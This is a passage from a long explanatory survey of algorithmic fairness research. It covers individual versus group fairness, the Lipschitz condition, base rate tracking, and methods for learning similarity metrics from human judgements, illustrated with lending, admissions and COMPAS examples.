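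A lender has two loan advertisements and wants to show the one with better terms only to the high cluster. If the clusters are at distance 1, the Lipschitz condition allows this, and the better offer reaches 10% of *S* and 90% of *T*. This seems fair, because people with better credit get a better product. But a lender hostile to *S* could replace the worse advertisement with a message designed to drive customers away. The lender would then lose 90% of its potential customers in *S* and only 10% of those in *T*.

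Adding parity to the program does not help much. Suppose everyone within a cluster must get the same chance of seeing the better offer, *p*₀ in the low cluster and *p*₁ in the high one. Parity requires

0.9*p*₀ + 0.1*p*₁ = 0.1*p*₀ + 0.9*p*₁,

which is true only if *p*₀ = *p*₁. Everyone must then have the same chance, and credit no longer matters.

### Fair affirmative action

Dwork and colleagues proposed to keep parity and give up part of the Lipschitz condition instead. They called the result "fair affirmative action". It has two steps:

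1. Move *S* onto *T* at the least cost. Each member of *S* gets a probability distribution over counterparts in *T*. Taken together, these distributions must cover *T* evenly, up to an error of ε, and similar members of *S* must get similar distributions. Among all such plans, choose the one with the smallest average distance between people and their counterparts.
2. Run the fairness linear program on *T* alone. The loss for each member of *T* also includes the losses of the members of *S* who may be matched with them. Each member of *S* then draws a counterpart and is treated as that person would be.

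This keeps parity between the groups up to ε and keeps the Lipschitz condition for any two people in the same group, but drops the condition for pairs with one person from each group. For total variation, the average over *S* of each member's worst violation with anyone in *T* is at most the average distance of the move.

In the credit example, the high-credit members of *S* get high-credit counterparts. To cover *T* evenly, each low-credit member must get a high-credit counterpart with probability 8/9. Suppose the program on *T* shows the better offer to the high cluster only. The chances of seeing it are then as follows:

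| Policy | *S*, low credit | *S*, high credit | *T*, low credit | *T*, high credit | Rate in *S* | Rate in *T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By credit cluster | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10% | 90% |
| Same chance *p* for everyone | *p* | *p* | *p* | *p* | *p* | *p* |
| Fair affirmative action | 0.89 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 90% | 90% |

The low-credit members of *T* are at a relative disadvantage, since they never see the better offer, while people from *S* with the same credit see it 89% of the time. The average violation is 0.8, which equals the 80% of *S* that is moved times the distance of 1. When groups differ this much, "fair" affirmative action gives one group a large preference, and the method's contribution is to use the metric to direct that preference.

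A simpler scheme would drop the constraints between the groups and add parity to the program, but a malicious lender could then favour the wrong members of *S* again. The least-cost move makes this harder because it matches strong members of *S* with strong members of *T* where possible. Dwork and colleagues also mentioned a variant in which the vendor has no say over the treatment of *S*, for instance because it knows little about the group. They left overlapping protected groups to future work.

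*Matching Code and Law* (2017) reaches a similar compromise. It holds that individual fairness typically conflicts with group fairness, and so applies individual fairness only within groups. It also says the correction should preserve differences within a group, because treating someone like a much less qualified member of their own group is hardly fairer than treating them quite differently from a similarly qualified one. The ordinary Lipschitz condition only limits differences in treatment, so it allows people with very different qualifications to be treated alike.

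### Learning Fair Representations

Both steps of fair affirmative action need a given metric and a fixed list of people. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013), which Dwork co-wrote, was the first attempt to learn a model with both kinds of fairness. The method learns *K* artificial records, called prototypes, and replaces each person's record with a set of probabilities of belonging to each prototype. The closer the record is to a prototype, the higher the probability. Each prototype has a score between 0 and 1, and a person's prediction is the average of these scores, weighted by the person's probabilities.

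Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

*A*z × *L*z + *A*x × *L*x + *A*y × *L*y.

*L*z is the sum, over all prototypes, of the difference between the two groups' average probabilities of belonging to each prototype. *L*x measures how badly the prototypes reconstruct the original records, and *L*y measures how far the predictions are from the true outcomes. The designer chooses the three weights.

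When *L*z is 0, the groups also have equal average predictions. Suppose two prototypes have scores of 0.9 and 0.2, and both groups belong to the first with an average probability of 0.6. Both groups then have an average prediction of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. Their approval rates are equal if the lender approves each applicant at random with a probability equal to their prediction, but not necessarily if it applies a cutoff.

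Zemel and colleagues tested the method on *Adult* with gender as the sensitive attribute, on 1,000 German bank customers, and on the records of 147,473 patients. On *Adult*, men's and women's probabilities of belonging to any prototype differed by at most 0.0027. The team could also reuse the representations to predict age instead of income, with accuracy less than 7% lower and a gap between men and women more than 97% smaller than for a model trained on the original records.

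To measure individual fairness, they introduced consistency, which compares each person's prediction with the average prediction for that person's nearest neighbours in the data. A value of 1 means no difference. On all three datasets, their method scored higher than the three alternatives they tested.

This is much weaker evidence of individual fairness than a Lipschitz guarantee. The neighbours are people with similar raw records, whether or not those records capture what matters for the task. A model that gives everyone the same prediction scores a perfect 1. Because consistency is an average, it can also hide pairs of similar people who get very different predictions. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2026) repeats this concern from other work and also reports a stricter measure, the 99th percentile, over all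 pairs, of the prediction gap divided by the distance. The 2013 method also learned separate feature weights for each group, so two people who differed only in gender could get different predictions.

### Proved and measured trade-offs

Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, proved that the two ideals conflict under specific conditions. They look for the smallest correction to a model's existing predictions, in squared error, that produces exact parity. With single-number predictions and two groups of equal size, this correction averages the groups' predictions at each percentile.

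Suppose a college predicts students' grades, and the women's predictions have the same distribution as the men's, shifted up by 0.4. The correction lowers every woman's prediction by 0.2 and raises every man's by 0.2. A woman and a man who both had 3.2 now have 3.0 and 3.4. If we measure similarity by the original prediction, the distance between them is 0, so their new predictions violate the Lipschitz condition for every constant *L*. Applying only a tenth of the correction would still violate it, because their predictions would differ by 0.04.

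In a February 2026 review covering methods that pursue both ideals, Benítez-Peña and colleagues cite this result as showing that the two are incompatible "except in trivial cases". That claim is broader than the theorem, which concerns only the most accurate way of reaching or approaching parity. Suppose two groups differ in income but have the same distribution of years in their current job. A lender that scores people on those years alone can satisfy both parity and the Lipschitz condition without giving everyone the same score. The trade-off is that its scores will probably be less accurate.

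Xu and Strohmer also considered a softer condition, under which people less than ε apart must get predictions less than δ apart. This condition allows some difference even between identical people. The full correction satisfies it if no prediction moves by more than (δ − ε)/2. In a test on 20,454 law students, with race as the sensitive attribute, their upper bound on how far any of a linear model's predicted grades could move was 0.959. The guarantee for full parity therefore requires δ to exceed ε by about 1.92, which is very permissive for grades, though the actual movements may have been much smaller than the bound. Their finding that 30% of this allowance permits 30% of the correction follows from the formula, so it isn't evidence of how severe the conflict is in practice.

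The review cites direct measurements from Wanying Zhou's 2022 doctoral thesis, which found that improving group fairness can worsen individual fairness. It may also lower accuracy. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) discusses COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. If its scores are equally well calibrated, so that a given score corresponds to the same actual risk in every group, using separate thresholds for each group lowers accuracy for at least one of them.

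Most methods in the review add two penalties to the training loss, one for gaps between groups and one for differences in predictions between similar people. The designer sets the weight of each penalty, and Benítez-Peña and colleagues found little guidance on how to choose them. The evidence for these methods is also narrow, as nine of the 15 they list were tested on *Adult*, where measured gaps depend heavily on the income cut-off. Only 56% of the reviewed methods have public code. Most require everyone's sensitive attributes during training, which real lenders and employers often don't have.

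### Whether the ideals themselves conflict

Binns (2019) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that the conflict is only apparent. The rule that like cases should be treated alike has no content until someone decides which similarities count, and that decision involves views about justice. In Binns's main example, a college compares applicants from groups A and B by their SAT scores and concludes that unjust obstacles lowered group A's scores by an average of 100 points. The college can then adopt either statistical parity or individual fairness with an adjusted metric, under which an applicant from A with 1500 points is similar to an applicant from B with 1600.

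If the college instead concludes that the difference comes from personal choices, it can compare raw scores and choose a group measure that accepts unequal admission rates, such as equal calibration. Binns therefore sees the conflict as one between two views of what causes the disparity, each with an individual and a group version. An applicant from B who complains of losing a place to someone with a lower raw score is disputing the college's view of group A's obstacles.

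Binns also denies that individual fairness treats people as individuals in any deep sense. Two people with the same recorded features get the same prediction even if their circumstances differ, so the model still generalises about a group, though a very small one.

*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) agrees that the conflict disappears if one assumes the groups are fundamentally equal. Dwork and colleagues had already suggested a similar idea as an alternative to their two-step method: find a new metric that is as close as possible to the old one but has a small Earthmover distance between the groups. They observed that some college admissions offices already add points to the scores of disadvantaged students.

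If group A's scores have the same distribution as group B's, shifted down by 100 points, adding 100 points to A's scores reduces the Earthmover distance between the groups to 0. By the bias theorem, every classifier that is fair under the new metric then satisfies parity. If A's scores are also more spread out, some distance remains. And if the college believes that injustice explains only 50 of the 100 points, the groups remain 50 points apart under the adjusted metric, so requiring full parity brings the conflict back.

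Binns's argument is therefore compatible with Xu and Strohmer's theorem, which measures similarity by the original predictions, the equivalent of the raw scores in the college example. Binns is right that the choice of metric can remove the conflict, but the disagreement is then about the metric, and someone has to defend a figure such as 100 points. Binns concedes that agreeing on such assumptions is empirically and politically difficult, and that individual fairness is particularly hard to put into practice because there is no clear process for choosing a metric.

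## Why the similarity metric is hard to specify

Suppose a university uses a model to score its applicants. Nina has 1420 on the SAT, an American admissions test scored from 400 to 1600. Her school is rated 9 out of 10 for quality, and she has no job. Oscar has 1240, comes from a school rated 4, and works 20 hours a week. The model scores Nina at 0.70 and Oscar at 0.62. To judge whether this gap of 0.08 is fair, somebody has to decide how far apart the two applicants are.

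### One classifier, two weightings

The university could adjust applicants' test scores for circumstances by adding points for each step their school's rating is below 10 and for each weekly hour of paid work. The distance between two applicants is then the difference between their adjusted scores divided by 1,200, the width of the SAT scale. The table compares a light adjustment with a heavy one.

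| | Light adjustment | Heavy adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Points per step of school rating below 10 | 8 | 20 |
| Points per weekly hour of work | 1 | 3 |
| Nina's adjusted score | 1420 + 8 = 1428 | 1420 + 20 = 1440 |
| Oscar's adjusted score | 1240 + 48 + 20 = 1308 | 1240 + 120 + 60 = 1420 |
| Distance | 120 / 1,200 = 0.1 | 20 / 1,200 = 0.017 |
| Is a gap of 0.08 fair (*L* = 1)? | Yes | No |

Both adjustments are defensible. An engineering department might prefer the light one, because its courses assume a certain level of mathematics and students who arrive below it tend to struggle, whatever the reason. The heavy one is defensible because a score of 1240 from a student at a weak school who also works 20 hours a week may show as much ability as 1420 from a student at a strong school. The university could settle part of this by checking how earlier students like Oscar did. But first-year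 grades, graduation rates and later earnings would probably give different weights, and the university would have to decide what its purpose is to choose between them.

The metric's form also matters. A simpler metric would multiply the difference in each feature by its weight and add the results. With the heavy weights, this gives 180 + 100 + 60 = 340 points, or a distance of 0.28. The university meant to make allowance for Oscar's circumstances, but this metric would let it score him much further below Nina, because every difference between them increases the distance and therefore the permitted gap in their scores.

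Even a single feature can be compared in several ways. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) distinguishes the distance between two people's totals from the distance between their trajectories. Two defendants with six arrests each over four years have the same total, but their trajectories are far apart if one person's arrests are becoming less frequent and the other's more frequent. Conversely, people with very different features can be similar for the purposes of the task. *Towards Fair Predictions* (Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a young, obese person and an old, fit person, who may have a similar risk of stroke.

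Researchers have developed methods for learning a similarity metric from people's judgements or from data. But *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) describes learning the metric from observed data without further context as an ill-posed problem, and attributes the limited adoption of individual fairness to this difficulty.

### Observed features and underlying traits

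A university uses test scores to estimate something like readiness for university work, which it cannot observe directly. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the "construct space", which contains the traits that ought to matter for a decision, from the "observed space", which contains the measured features. The same distinction applies to outcomes, since a university wants to know how well a student will do but observes a grade average.

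In this framework, fairness concerns underlying traits, but a model has access only to observed features. A designer therefore has to make an assumption about how the features measure the traits, and Friedler and colleagues describe two opposing ones.

Under the "what you see is what you get" assumption, measurement roughly preserves the distances between people, so a model that is Lipschitz on the observed features is also fair with respect to the underlying traits. For example, if measurement never stretches a distance by more than 10%, a model with *L* = 1 on the observed features has *L* of at most 1.1 on the underlying traits.

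Under "we're all equal", the groups are essentially alike in their underlying traits, so any gap between their observed features comes from distorted measurement. Two equally able applicants may look 180 points apart, and a model that is fair by the observed distances can treat them very differently. Friedler and colleagues concluded that no method can guarantee individual fairness when measurement distorts groups differently. They also allow people to adopt "we're all equal" as a policy if they think groups do differ but the decision should disregard differences outside anyone's control.

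Nobody can check either assumption from the observed features alone. "We're all equal" also doesn't provide a metric for individuals. If two groups are equally able overall, matching people by their rank within each group, so that the best tenth of one is similar to the best tenth of the other, works only if the distortion preserves the order within each group. If the distortion mainly affects people who work 20 hours a week, matching by rank underestimates them and overestimates other members of their group.

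### Similar treatment can still be unfair

Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argued that individual fairness cannot serve as the definition of fairness and that nobody should use it alone. One of Fleisher's four objections is that treating similar people similarly isn't enough. A system that rejects every applicant treats similar applicants similarly, yet capable students could rightly complain. Defendants could also rightly complain if a developer raised everyone's risk score by the same amount for no reason, even though the Lipschitz condition would still hold because the differences between scores would not change.

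The best reply is that these people have a different kind of complaint. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, hold that fairness always involves a comparison. Suppose a university rejects an applicant who later graduates with distinction elsewhere. This may only show that the university made a mistake. A claim of unfairness is more convincing if a friend from the same school was admitted with lower grades.

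Fleisher considers a similar reply and rejects it, because an applicant who called universal rejection unfair wouldn't seem to be misusing the word. The disagreement is partly about what "unfair" means. In the 2012 framework, the condition only restricts a vendor who is minimising a loss, and a university that needs students incurs a large loss by rejecting everyone. But then the university's own interests protect the applicants, and a court that loses nothing by overestimating risk may have no such interest.

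Similar treatment may not always be necessary either. Fleisher cites Johnson and Jordan, who pointed out that a strict distance-based version of the principle would forbid sharp legal cut-offs such as a minimum driving age.

### Judges can share a bias

A metric based on human judgements of similarity inherits the judges' biases. Asking more people reduces random errors, but not errors that the judges share. Suppose the right distance between two applicants is 0.05, but racial bias leads judges to give 0.15 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average of 100 answers will typically be within about 0.01 of 0.15, and more answers will bring it closer to 0.15, not to 0.05. This happens whether the judges are unaware of their bias or conceal it.

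Fleisher accepts that ethics cannot do without human judgement. Philosophers often test their intuitions about cases against general principles and revise whichever seems less secure, a method known as reflective equilibrium. Designers could likewise treat judgements of similarity as evidence they may overrule. Fleisher also recommends checking group measures alongside the metric, since they may reveal a bias against one group that the people judging similarity share, although group measures can also be biased.

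Another advantage of an explicit metric is that auditors can examine it. They can enter pairs of applicants who differ only in race and see whether the distance is 0, which they can't do with an admissions officer's impressions.

### Moral judgements come before the metric

The hardest objection to answer is that specifying the metric already requires the judgements about fairness that individual fairness was supposed to supply. This resembles Binns's point about treating like cases alike. Fleisher compares two universities. One trains its model on past decisions that favoured white applicants. The model learns the same preference, and it predicts success accurately because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. The other university, much like the college in Binns's example, adds points to Black applicants' test scores to allow for bias in the test and unequal access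 to preparation. Each model satisfies the Lipschitz condition under a suitable metric. The first university's use of race is clearly worse, but similarity doesn't explain why.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* finds the same gap in the dispute over COMPAS, where both sides could claim to treat like cases alike. Critics can argue that people who go on to behave alike should get the same risk score whatever their race, while defenders can argue that people with the same score should be equally likely to reoffend.

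Discrimination law has a version of this problem. *Mutatis Mutandis* (2024) explains that most tools for detecting discrimination compare the complainant with a "comparator", a similar person who differs in the protected trait. Whoever makes the comparison must first decide who counts as similar.

Borrowing a metric from elsewhere is also risky because of this objection. Dwork and colleagues suggested starting from AALIM, a cardiology system that helped doctors diagnose patients by looking for similar ones. Fleisher doubts that a metric for diagnosis would contain the moral judgements that a fairness metric needs.

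Dwork and colleagues proposed keeping the metric public and open to revision, rather than expecting the mathematics to produce it. Where the true similarities are unknown, they suggested using the best approximation that society can agree on. They pointed out that lenders already compare people by credit scores, and colleges by combinations of grades and test results, and they argued for making such metrics public.

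This is probably the best defence available. Fleisher concedes that a metric could usefully collect people's moral judgements, and that the Lipschitz condition would then help find violations of them. Oscar can challenge a published rule that gives him 8 points per step of school rating, but he can't challenge an unrecorded impression. However, if the engineering department and the admissions office still disagree about the 8 points after the rule is published, one of them has to prevail.

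Dwork and colleagues also raised the idea of letting people choose from a menu of metrics. *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (Eva, 2024) objects that someone with an optimistic view of race relations might choose a metric that ignores racial bias. The model would then count as fair to that person merely because they chose that metric.

Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, surveyed the public to find out whether a metric for judging risk scores in criminal justice should include race, sex and age. They showed 234 people 14 pairs of real defendants with similar criminal records. In each pair, a model had classed one defendant as low risk and the other as high risk. Some participants saw only the records, and others also saw the defendants' race, sex or age. They reasoned that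 adding a feature that made people more willing to call the different outcomes fair would make the metric worse at identifying similar defendants. Participants rated the outcomes fair 54% of the time with the records alone, 56% with race, 54% with sex and 58% with age, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless concluded, largely for legal and moral reasons, that the metric should include age and sex and ignore race. Of the three, American courts scrutinise classifications by race most strictly and those by age least strictly. They also argued that almost everyone would object if two defendants who differed only in race received opposite classifications. Their argument for including age was partly practical, since courts may apply different standards of proof to a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old, and a metric based only on convictions could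 therefore place two very similar people far apart. The survey itself could not separate race from sex or age, which supports Fleisher's objection.

In 54% of ratings, participants accepted opposite classifications for defendants whom the researchers had selected as highly similar. This makes any metric based on criminal records harder to justify. Either participants cared about small differences, such as one conviction versus two, or many of them don't accept that similar people must get similar scores. Nguyen and colleagues also report that no American statute or regulation has yet implemented individual fairness.

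### Values without a common scale

A metric must express every difference as a single number, but Fleisher argues that some values can't be converted into one another at a fixed rate. Two applicants, Bridget and Claire, both have a grade average of 3.8 and an SAT score of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity, Claire has won science competitions, and the admissions committee can't decide between them. Claire then retakes the test and gets 1320, but the committee still can't decide, which seems reasonable. If the two had been exactly equal before, the extra 20 points should have decided it in Claire's favor.

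This becomes an argument against metrics if we treat Alice (*A*) as the ideal applicant and measure how far the others are from her. Bridget is *B*, Claire with 1300 is *C*, and Claire with 1320 is *C*+.

1. The committee could not choose between Bridget and Claire, so *d*(*A*, *B*) = *d*(*A*, *C*).
2. It still could not choose after the retake, so *d*(*A*, *B*) = *d*(*A*, *C*+).
3. The new score improved Claire's application, so *d*(*A*, *C*+) < *d*(*A*, *C*).

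The two equations imply that *d*(*A*, *C*) and *d*(*A*, *C*+) are equal, which contradicts the third line, so no metric can represent the committee's judgements.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that indecision means exact equality. Suppose the distances are 0.20 for Bridget, 0.22 for Claire and 0.21 for Claire after the retake, and that the committee treats differences below 0.03 as too close to call unless the applications are otherwise identical. A metric can then represent all the committee's judgements. Fleisher could answer that these numbers are more precise than the committee's values, and that the committee might remain undecided even after a much larger improvement.

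A regulator can also use the Lipschitz condition without choosing a single metric. It could require the model to satisfy every metric the regulator considers reasonable, which means using the smallest distance any of them gives for each pair of people. Nina's and Oscar's scores could then differ by at most 0.017. But each additional metric can only tighten the limits, so if the metrics disagree enough, almost everyone must get the same score.

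Fleisher suggests replacing the metric with a partial ranking, which would contain less information because it doesn't measure the size of differences. A related idea is meritocratic fairness, under which a decision-maker must never prefer a less qualified person to a more qualified one. Unlike the Lipschitz condition, meritocratic fairness also identifies who has been wronged, which Ben-David and colleagues consider essential. But Fleisher warns that existing injustice affects people's qualifications. A ranking by test scores alone would put Nina ahead of Oscar without accounting for this.

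Maxmin fairness, a definition used in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, needs no similarity metric. A selection process satisfies it if raising one person's chance of a good outcome would always lower the chance of someone whose own chance is no higher. With 1,000 applicants, 100 places and no other rules, everyone gets a 10% chance. Any preference for able applicants must come from the rules about which selections are allowed.

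### Base rate tracking

Some researchers respond to these difficulties by comparing groups instead. Wang and colleagues, who cite Fleisher's paper, measure how often a model correctly ranks two patients from different groups by risk. Eva goes further and argues that the individual metric has no satisfactory source. A second model could supply the metric by selecting and weighting the features that best predict the outcome, but that model might be unfair too, and checking it with the Lipschitz condition would require another metric. Several models may also be about equally accurate but rely on different features, so each would give a different metric.

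Eva proposes a criterion called base rate tracking. The base rate of a group is the share of its members who have the trait that the model predicts, for example those who default on a loan. For two groups *G* and *H*, the criterion requires

average score of *G* − average score of *H* = base rate of *G* − base rate of *H*.

If 30% of one group and 20% of the other default, their average risk scores must differ by exactly 10 percentage points. Capping the difference at 10 points is a group version of the Lipschitz condition, but the 2012 definition has no counterpart to the requirement that the difference be at least 10 points.

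The criterion needs only scores, outcomes and group membership, so researchers can easily apply it to existing systems. *Reevaluating COMPAS* used four measures to compare COMPAS's average scores for different ethnic groups with actual reoffending, and found significant deviations on all four.

Base rate tracking does not protect individuals. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example in which two of three Asian people and one of three Hispanic people have the predicted trait. The model gives every Asian person a score of 2/3 and every Hispanic person a score of 1/3. The average scores match the base rates exactly, so the model satisfies the criterion, even though its scores vary only by ethnicity. Two people who differ only in ethnicity can therefore get scores of 2/3 and 1/3, the kind of gap that individual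 fairness is meant to prevent.

Eva acknowledges that the criterion misses errors within a group, because swapping the scores of a strong and a weak applicant from the same group does not change the group's average. The criterion is also poor at detecting "reverse tokenism", in which a bank refuses one excellent majority applicant so that it can deny discriminating against minorities. Eva replies that the Lipschitz condition detects such cases only once someone has specified a metric, and that other group measures, such as error rates, would reveal swaps if there were many of them.

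Stewart and colleagues proved that base rate tracking and equalised odds can both hold only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. Their version of equalised odds requires people with the trait to have the same average score in every group, and likewise people without it.

Under equalised odds, people without the trait have the same average score *p* in both groups, and people with it have the same average score *q*. A group with base rate μ then has an average score of *p* + μ(*q* − *p*), so the two groups' averages differ by (*q* − *p*) times the difference between their base rates. Since *q* − *p* is at most 1, and equals 1 only for a perfect model, the averages never differ by more than the base rates do. The conflict therefore comes entirely from requiring the averages to differ by at least as much as the base rates. A regulator could keep the upper limit on the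 difference, which resembles the Lipschitz condition, together with equalised odds.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions the same demand on moral grounds. Airports screen everyone's bags even though passengers pose different risks, and this seems fair.

Base rate tracking doesn't remove the need for moral judgement either, because someone must choose the groups. If every person counted as a separate group, each base rate would be 0 or 1, and only a perfect model could pass in any realistic population. The base rates also come from observed data. If the police arrest members of one group more often for the same conduct, a model that tracks arrest rates will reproduce the difference. Eva treats this as a separate problem, arguing that statistical criteria assess a model's predictions, not the data collection.

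## Learning the metric from people and from data

Many people could say which of two applicants is more like a third, or point to a pair that a model has treated unfairly, even though few could write a formula for how similar two applicants are. Several methods turn these judgments into a metric, or into constraints that replace one. Others start from records that someone already considers alike.

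### Comparisons by an arbiter

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, imagined a fair-minded arbiter who knows the field and can recognise similarity without being able to define it. The arbiter answers two kinds of question: comparisons, such as whether Nina is more like Oscar or more like a third applicant, and numerical questions, such as how far apart Nina and Oscar are on a scale from 0 to 1. People find it hard to give consistent numbers, so the method uses as few numerical questions as possible.

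It also doesn't try to recover the arbiter's metric *D* exactly. It looks for a submetric, a function *D′* that never overstates a distance by more than a small error α:

*D′*(*x*, *y*) ≤ *D*(*x*, *y*) + α.

Suppose the arbiter places Nina and Oscar 0.10 apart. If the learned distance is 0.06, the model may score them at most 0.06 apart, which is stricter than necessary but still fair. If the learned distance is 0.20, the model may score them twice as far apart as the arbiter would accept. Understating distances can reduce accuracy but not fairness, though a submetric that is 0 everywhere would force the model to give everybody the same score. Ilvento therefore also measures how many pairs keep a reasonable fraction of their true distance.

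To build a submetric, the method picks one person *r*, called the representative, and sets

*D*r(*x*, *y*) = |*D*(*r*, *x*) − *D*(*r*, *y*)|.

If Nina is 0.30 from *r* and Oscar is 0.24 from *r*, the triangle inequality implies that they are at least 0.06 apart, so this formula never overstates. The method finds the distances from *r* as follows:

1. Sort everyone by distance from *r*, using only comparisons ("is *r* more like *x* or *y*?").
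2. Ask for the numerical distance from *r* to the first and last person on the list.
3. If the two numbers differ by more than α, split the list in half and repeat step 2 for each half. Otherwise, give everyone on that stretch the first person's distance.

Sorting 1,000 applicants takes roughly 10,000 comparisons. With α = 0.05, the arbiter then answers 64 numerical questions if the distances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and about 250 in the worst case.

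One representative is rarely enough, because two people who are both 0.3 from *r* get a distance of 0, although they could be up to 0.6 apart. Using several representatives and taking the largest distance reduces this error and still never overstates the true distance. The number needed depends on how closely people cluster. If everyone in some part of the population has at least 4% of all people within a distance of 0.01, Ilvento's bound gives a 95% chance that 156 random representatives are enough to estimate every distance involving that part to within 0.06, apart from the rounding error α. For 1,000 applicants, that means about 1.5 million comparisons, far more than any arbiter could make. Ilvento calls the guarantees conservative and suggests choosing representatives more carefully, for example by skipping people who are close to an earlier one.

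A more realistic version lets the arbiter answer "too close to call" and give slightly wrong numbers. For people the arbiter never saw, the method trains classifiers to predict whether they are within a given distance of each representative. This works only if the recorded features contain enough information for this prediction. If they don't, Ilvento argues, the decision should perhaps stay with humans.

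The main results assume a single arbiter, or several who always agree. For small disagreements, Ilvento suggests using the smallest distance that any arbiter gives. Strong disagreements call for a discussion, and Ilvento sees an advantage in discussing specific pairs of people instead of general principles. The paper is theoretical and includes no trial with real arbiters.

### Pairs that should be treated alike

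Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, do not use a metric. They show a participant two people, *A* and *B*, and offer four answers: the model must treat them the same, treat *A* at least as well as *B*, treat *B* at least as well as *A*, or meet no requirement for this pair. The answers become constraints on each person's chance of a good outcome. Unlike a metric, which is symmetric, these constraints can require that one person be treated no worse than the other. But participants can't indicate that two people are somewhat similar.

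Satisfying every constraint exactly may be impossible, so the designer sets two tolerances. The first, γ, is the gap allowed within a pair. The second, η, limits the average excess over γ, with each pair weighted by the share of participants who asked for that constraint. In the paper's example, an umpire penalised Serena Williams for arguing, and fellow tennis player James Blake said he had got away with worse. If an umpire lets Blake off 80% of the time and Williams 50%, the gap is 0.3, so when γ is 0.1 the excess is 0.2.

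In one study, 43 undergraduates each saw 50 random pairs of defendants from Broward County, Florida, whom COMPAS had scored, and judged whether the two defendants in each pair should be treated equally. The students saw each defendant's sex, age, race, criminal record and current charge, but not whether the defendant had reoffended. Their judgments produced 1,432 constraints.

The team then trained a separate model under each student's constraints. Without constraints, the model was wrong about 32% of defendants, compared with 50% for random guessing. For some students, unfairness could be greatly reduced with very little loss of accuracy, but for others, the error rate rose towards that of random guessing in proportion to the reduction in unfairness. Students who imposed more constraints tended to get models with higher error rates (a correlation of 0.69 at γ = 0.3). But even among students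 with about 16 constraints, error rates differed by nearly 8 percentage points, so the choice of pairs also mattered. With all the students' constraints combined, a model could match the unconstrained error rate while violating the average constraint by about 0.25.

Jung and colleagues call these findings preliminary. The students were not people affected by COMPAS, and the error rates come from the models' training data. The study also measured how much enforcing each student's views increased a model's error, but not how often two students agreed about the same pair.

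### Learning from complaints

A regulator who can't answer questions in advance may still recognise an unfair decision afterwards. *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (Gillen, Jung and colleagues, 2018) presents a learner for this situation. In each round, *k* people apply for a loan, each described by *m* features. The lender assigns each applicant a probability of being chosen, draws one applicant according to those probabilities, and finds out how profitable that loan was. The regulator then names every pair of applicants whose probabilities differed by more than the distance between the two people, without saying by how much.

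The method assumes that the regulator's unstated metric is a Mahalanobis distance. This is an ordinary straight-line distance, measured after a matrix *A* has rescaled and mixed the features:

*d*(*x*, *y*) = ‖*Ax* − *Ay*‖, or equivalently *d*(*x*, *y*)² = (*x* − *y*)ᵀ Σ (*x* − *y*) with Σ = *A*ᵀ*A*.

A diagonal Σ weights each feature separately. Nonzero off-diagonal entries allow a difference in one feature to offset a difference in another. The university's heavily adjusted test score gives a metric of the second type, in which *A* is a single row with entries 1 for the SAT score, −20 for the school rating and 3 for hours of work, all divided by 1,200.

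Gillen and colleagues proved that the number of rounds with a violation larger than ε is at most proportional to *k*²*m*² log(*m*/ε), however long the lender operates. The lender's total shortfall compared with the best fair policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. To learn quickly, the lender should act on a metric in the middle of those that fit the complaints so far, because each new complaint then rules out many candidates, but to earn the most it should act on the most permissive one.

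Because of the logarithm, higher precision raises the bound only slightly, but the other factors are large. With 10 applicants and 5 features, *k*²*m*² is already 2,500, so the guarantee allows unfair treatment in many rounds before the complaints stop. The regulator must also check all 45 pairs in every round. The constraint applies only within a round, so two identical applicants in different rounds can have very different chances. Gillen and colleagues chose this so that early mistakes would not constrain the lender permanently.

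*Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020) removed the assumption about the metric's form. An auditor still only reports violations, and both the number of violations and the lender's shortfall grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

### Ratings by former jurors

Asking about pairs is slow, and many organisations already have records of how people judged individual cases. Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, tried to learn a metric from such judgements. They recruited 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury, and kept the answers of the 20 who passed attention checks and took at least 45 minutes. Each participant read the demographics and criminal histories of the same 200 defendants. For each defendant, they rated how likely the person was to commit another crime within two years on a five-point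 scale, said whether the person should get bail, and reported how confident they were in that decision.

The participants used the scale very differently from one another. On average they would have granted bail to 43% of the defendants they rated "likely" to reoffend, but individual rates ranged from 0% to 96%. For defendants rated "extremely likely", the average was 19% and the range was 0% to 77%. Wang and colleagues report no statistic for agreement on individual defendants.

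The team fitted Mahalanobis metrics with three existing algorithms. Two of these treat defendants with the same rating as similar and all others as dissimilar. The third, LSML, also uses the order of the ratings, so it can learn that a 2 is closer to a 3 than to a 5. The team trained each metric on 140 defendants, tested it on the other 60, and repeated this ten times with different splits. The learned metrics were only slightly better than straight-line distance at predicting a defendant's rating from the five nearest neighbours, but clearly better at predicting which of two defendants had a rating closer to a third's.

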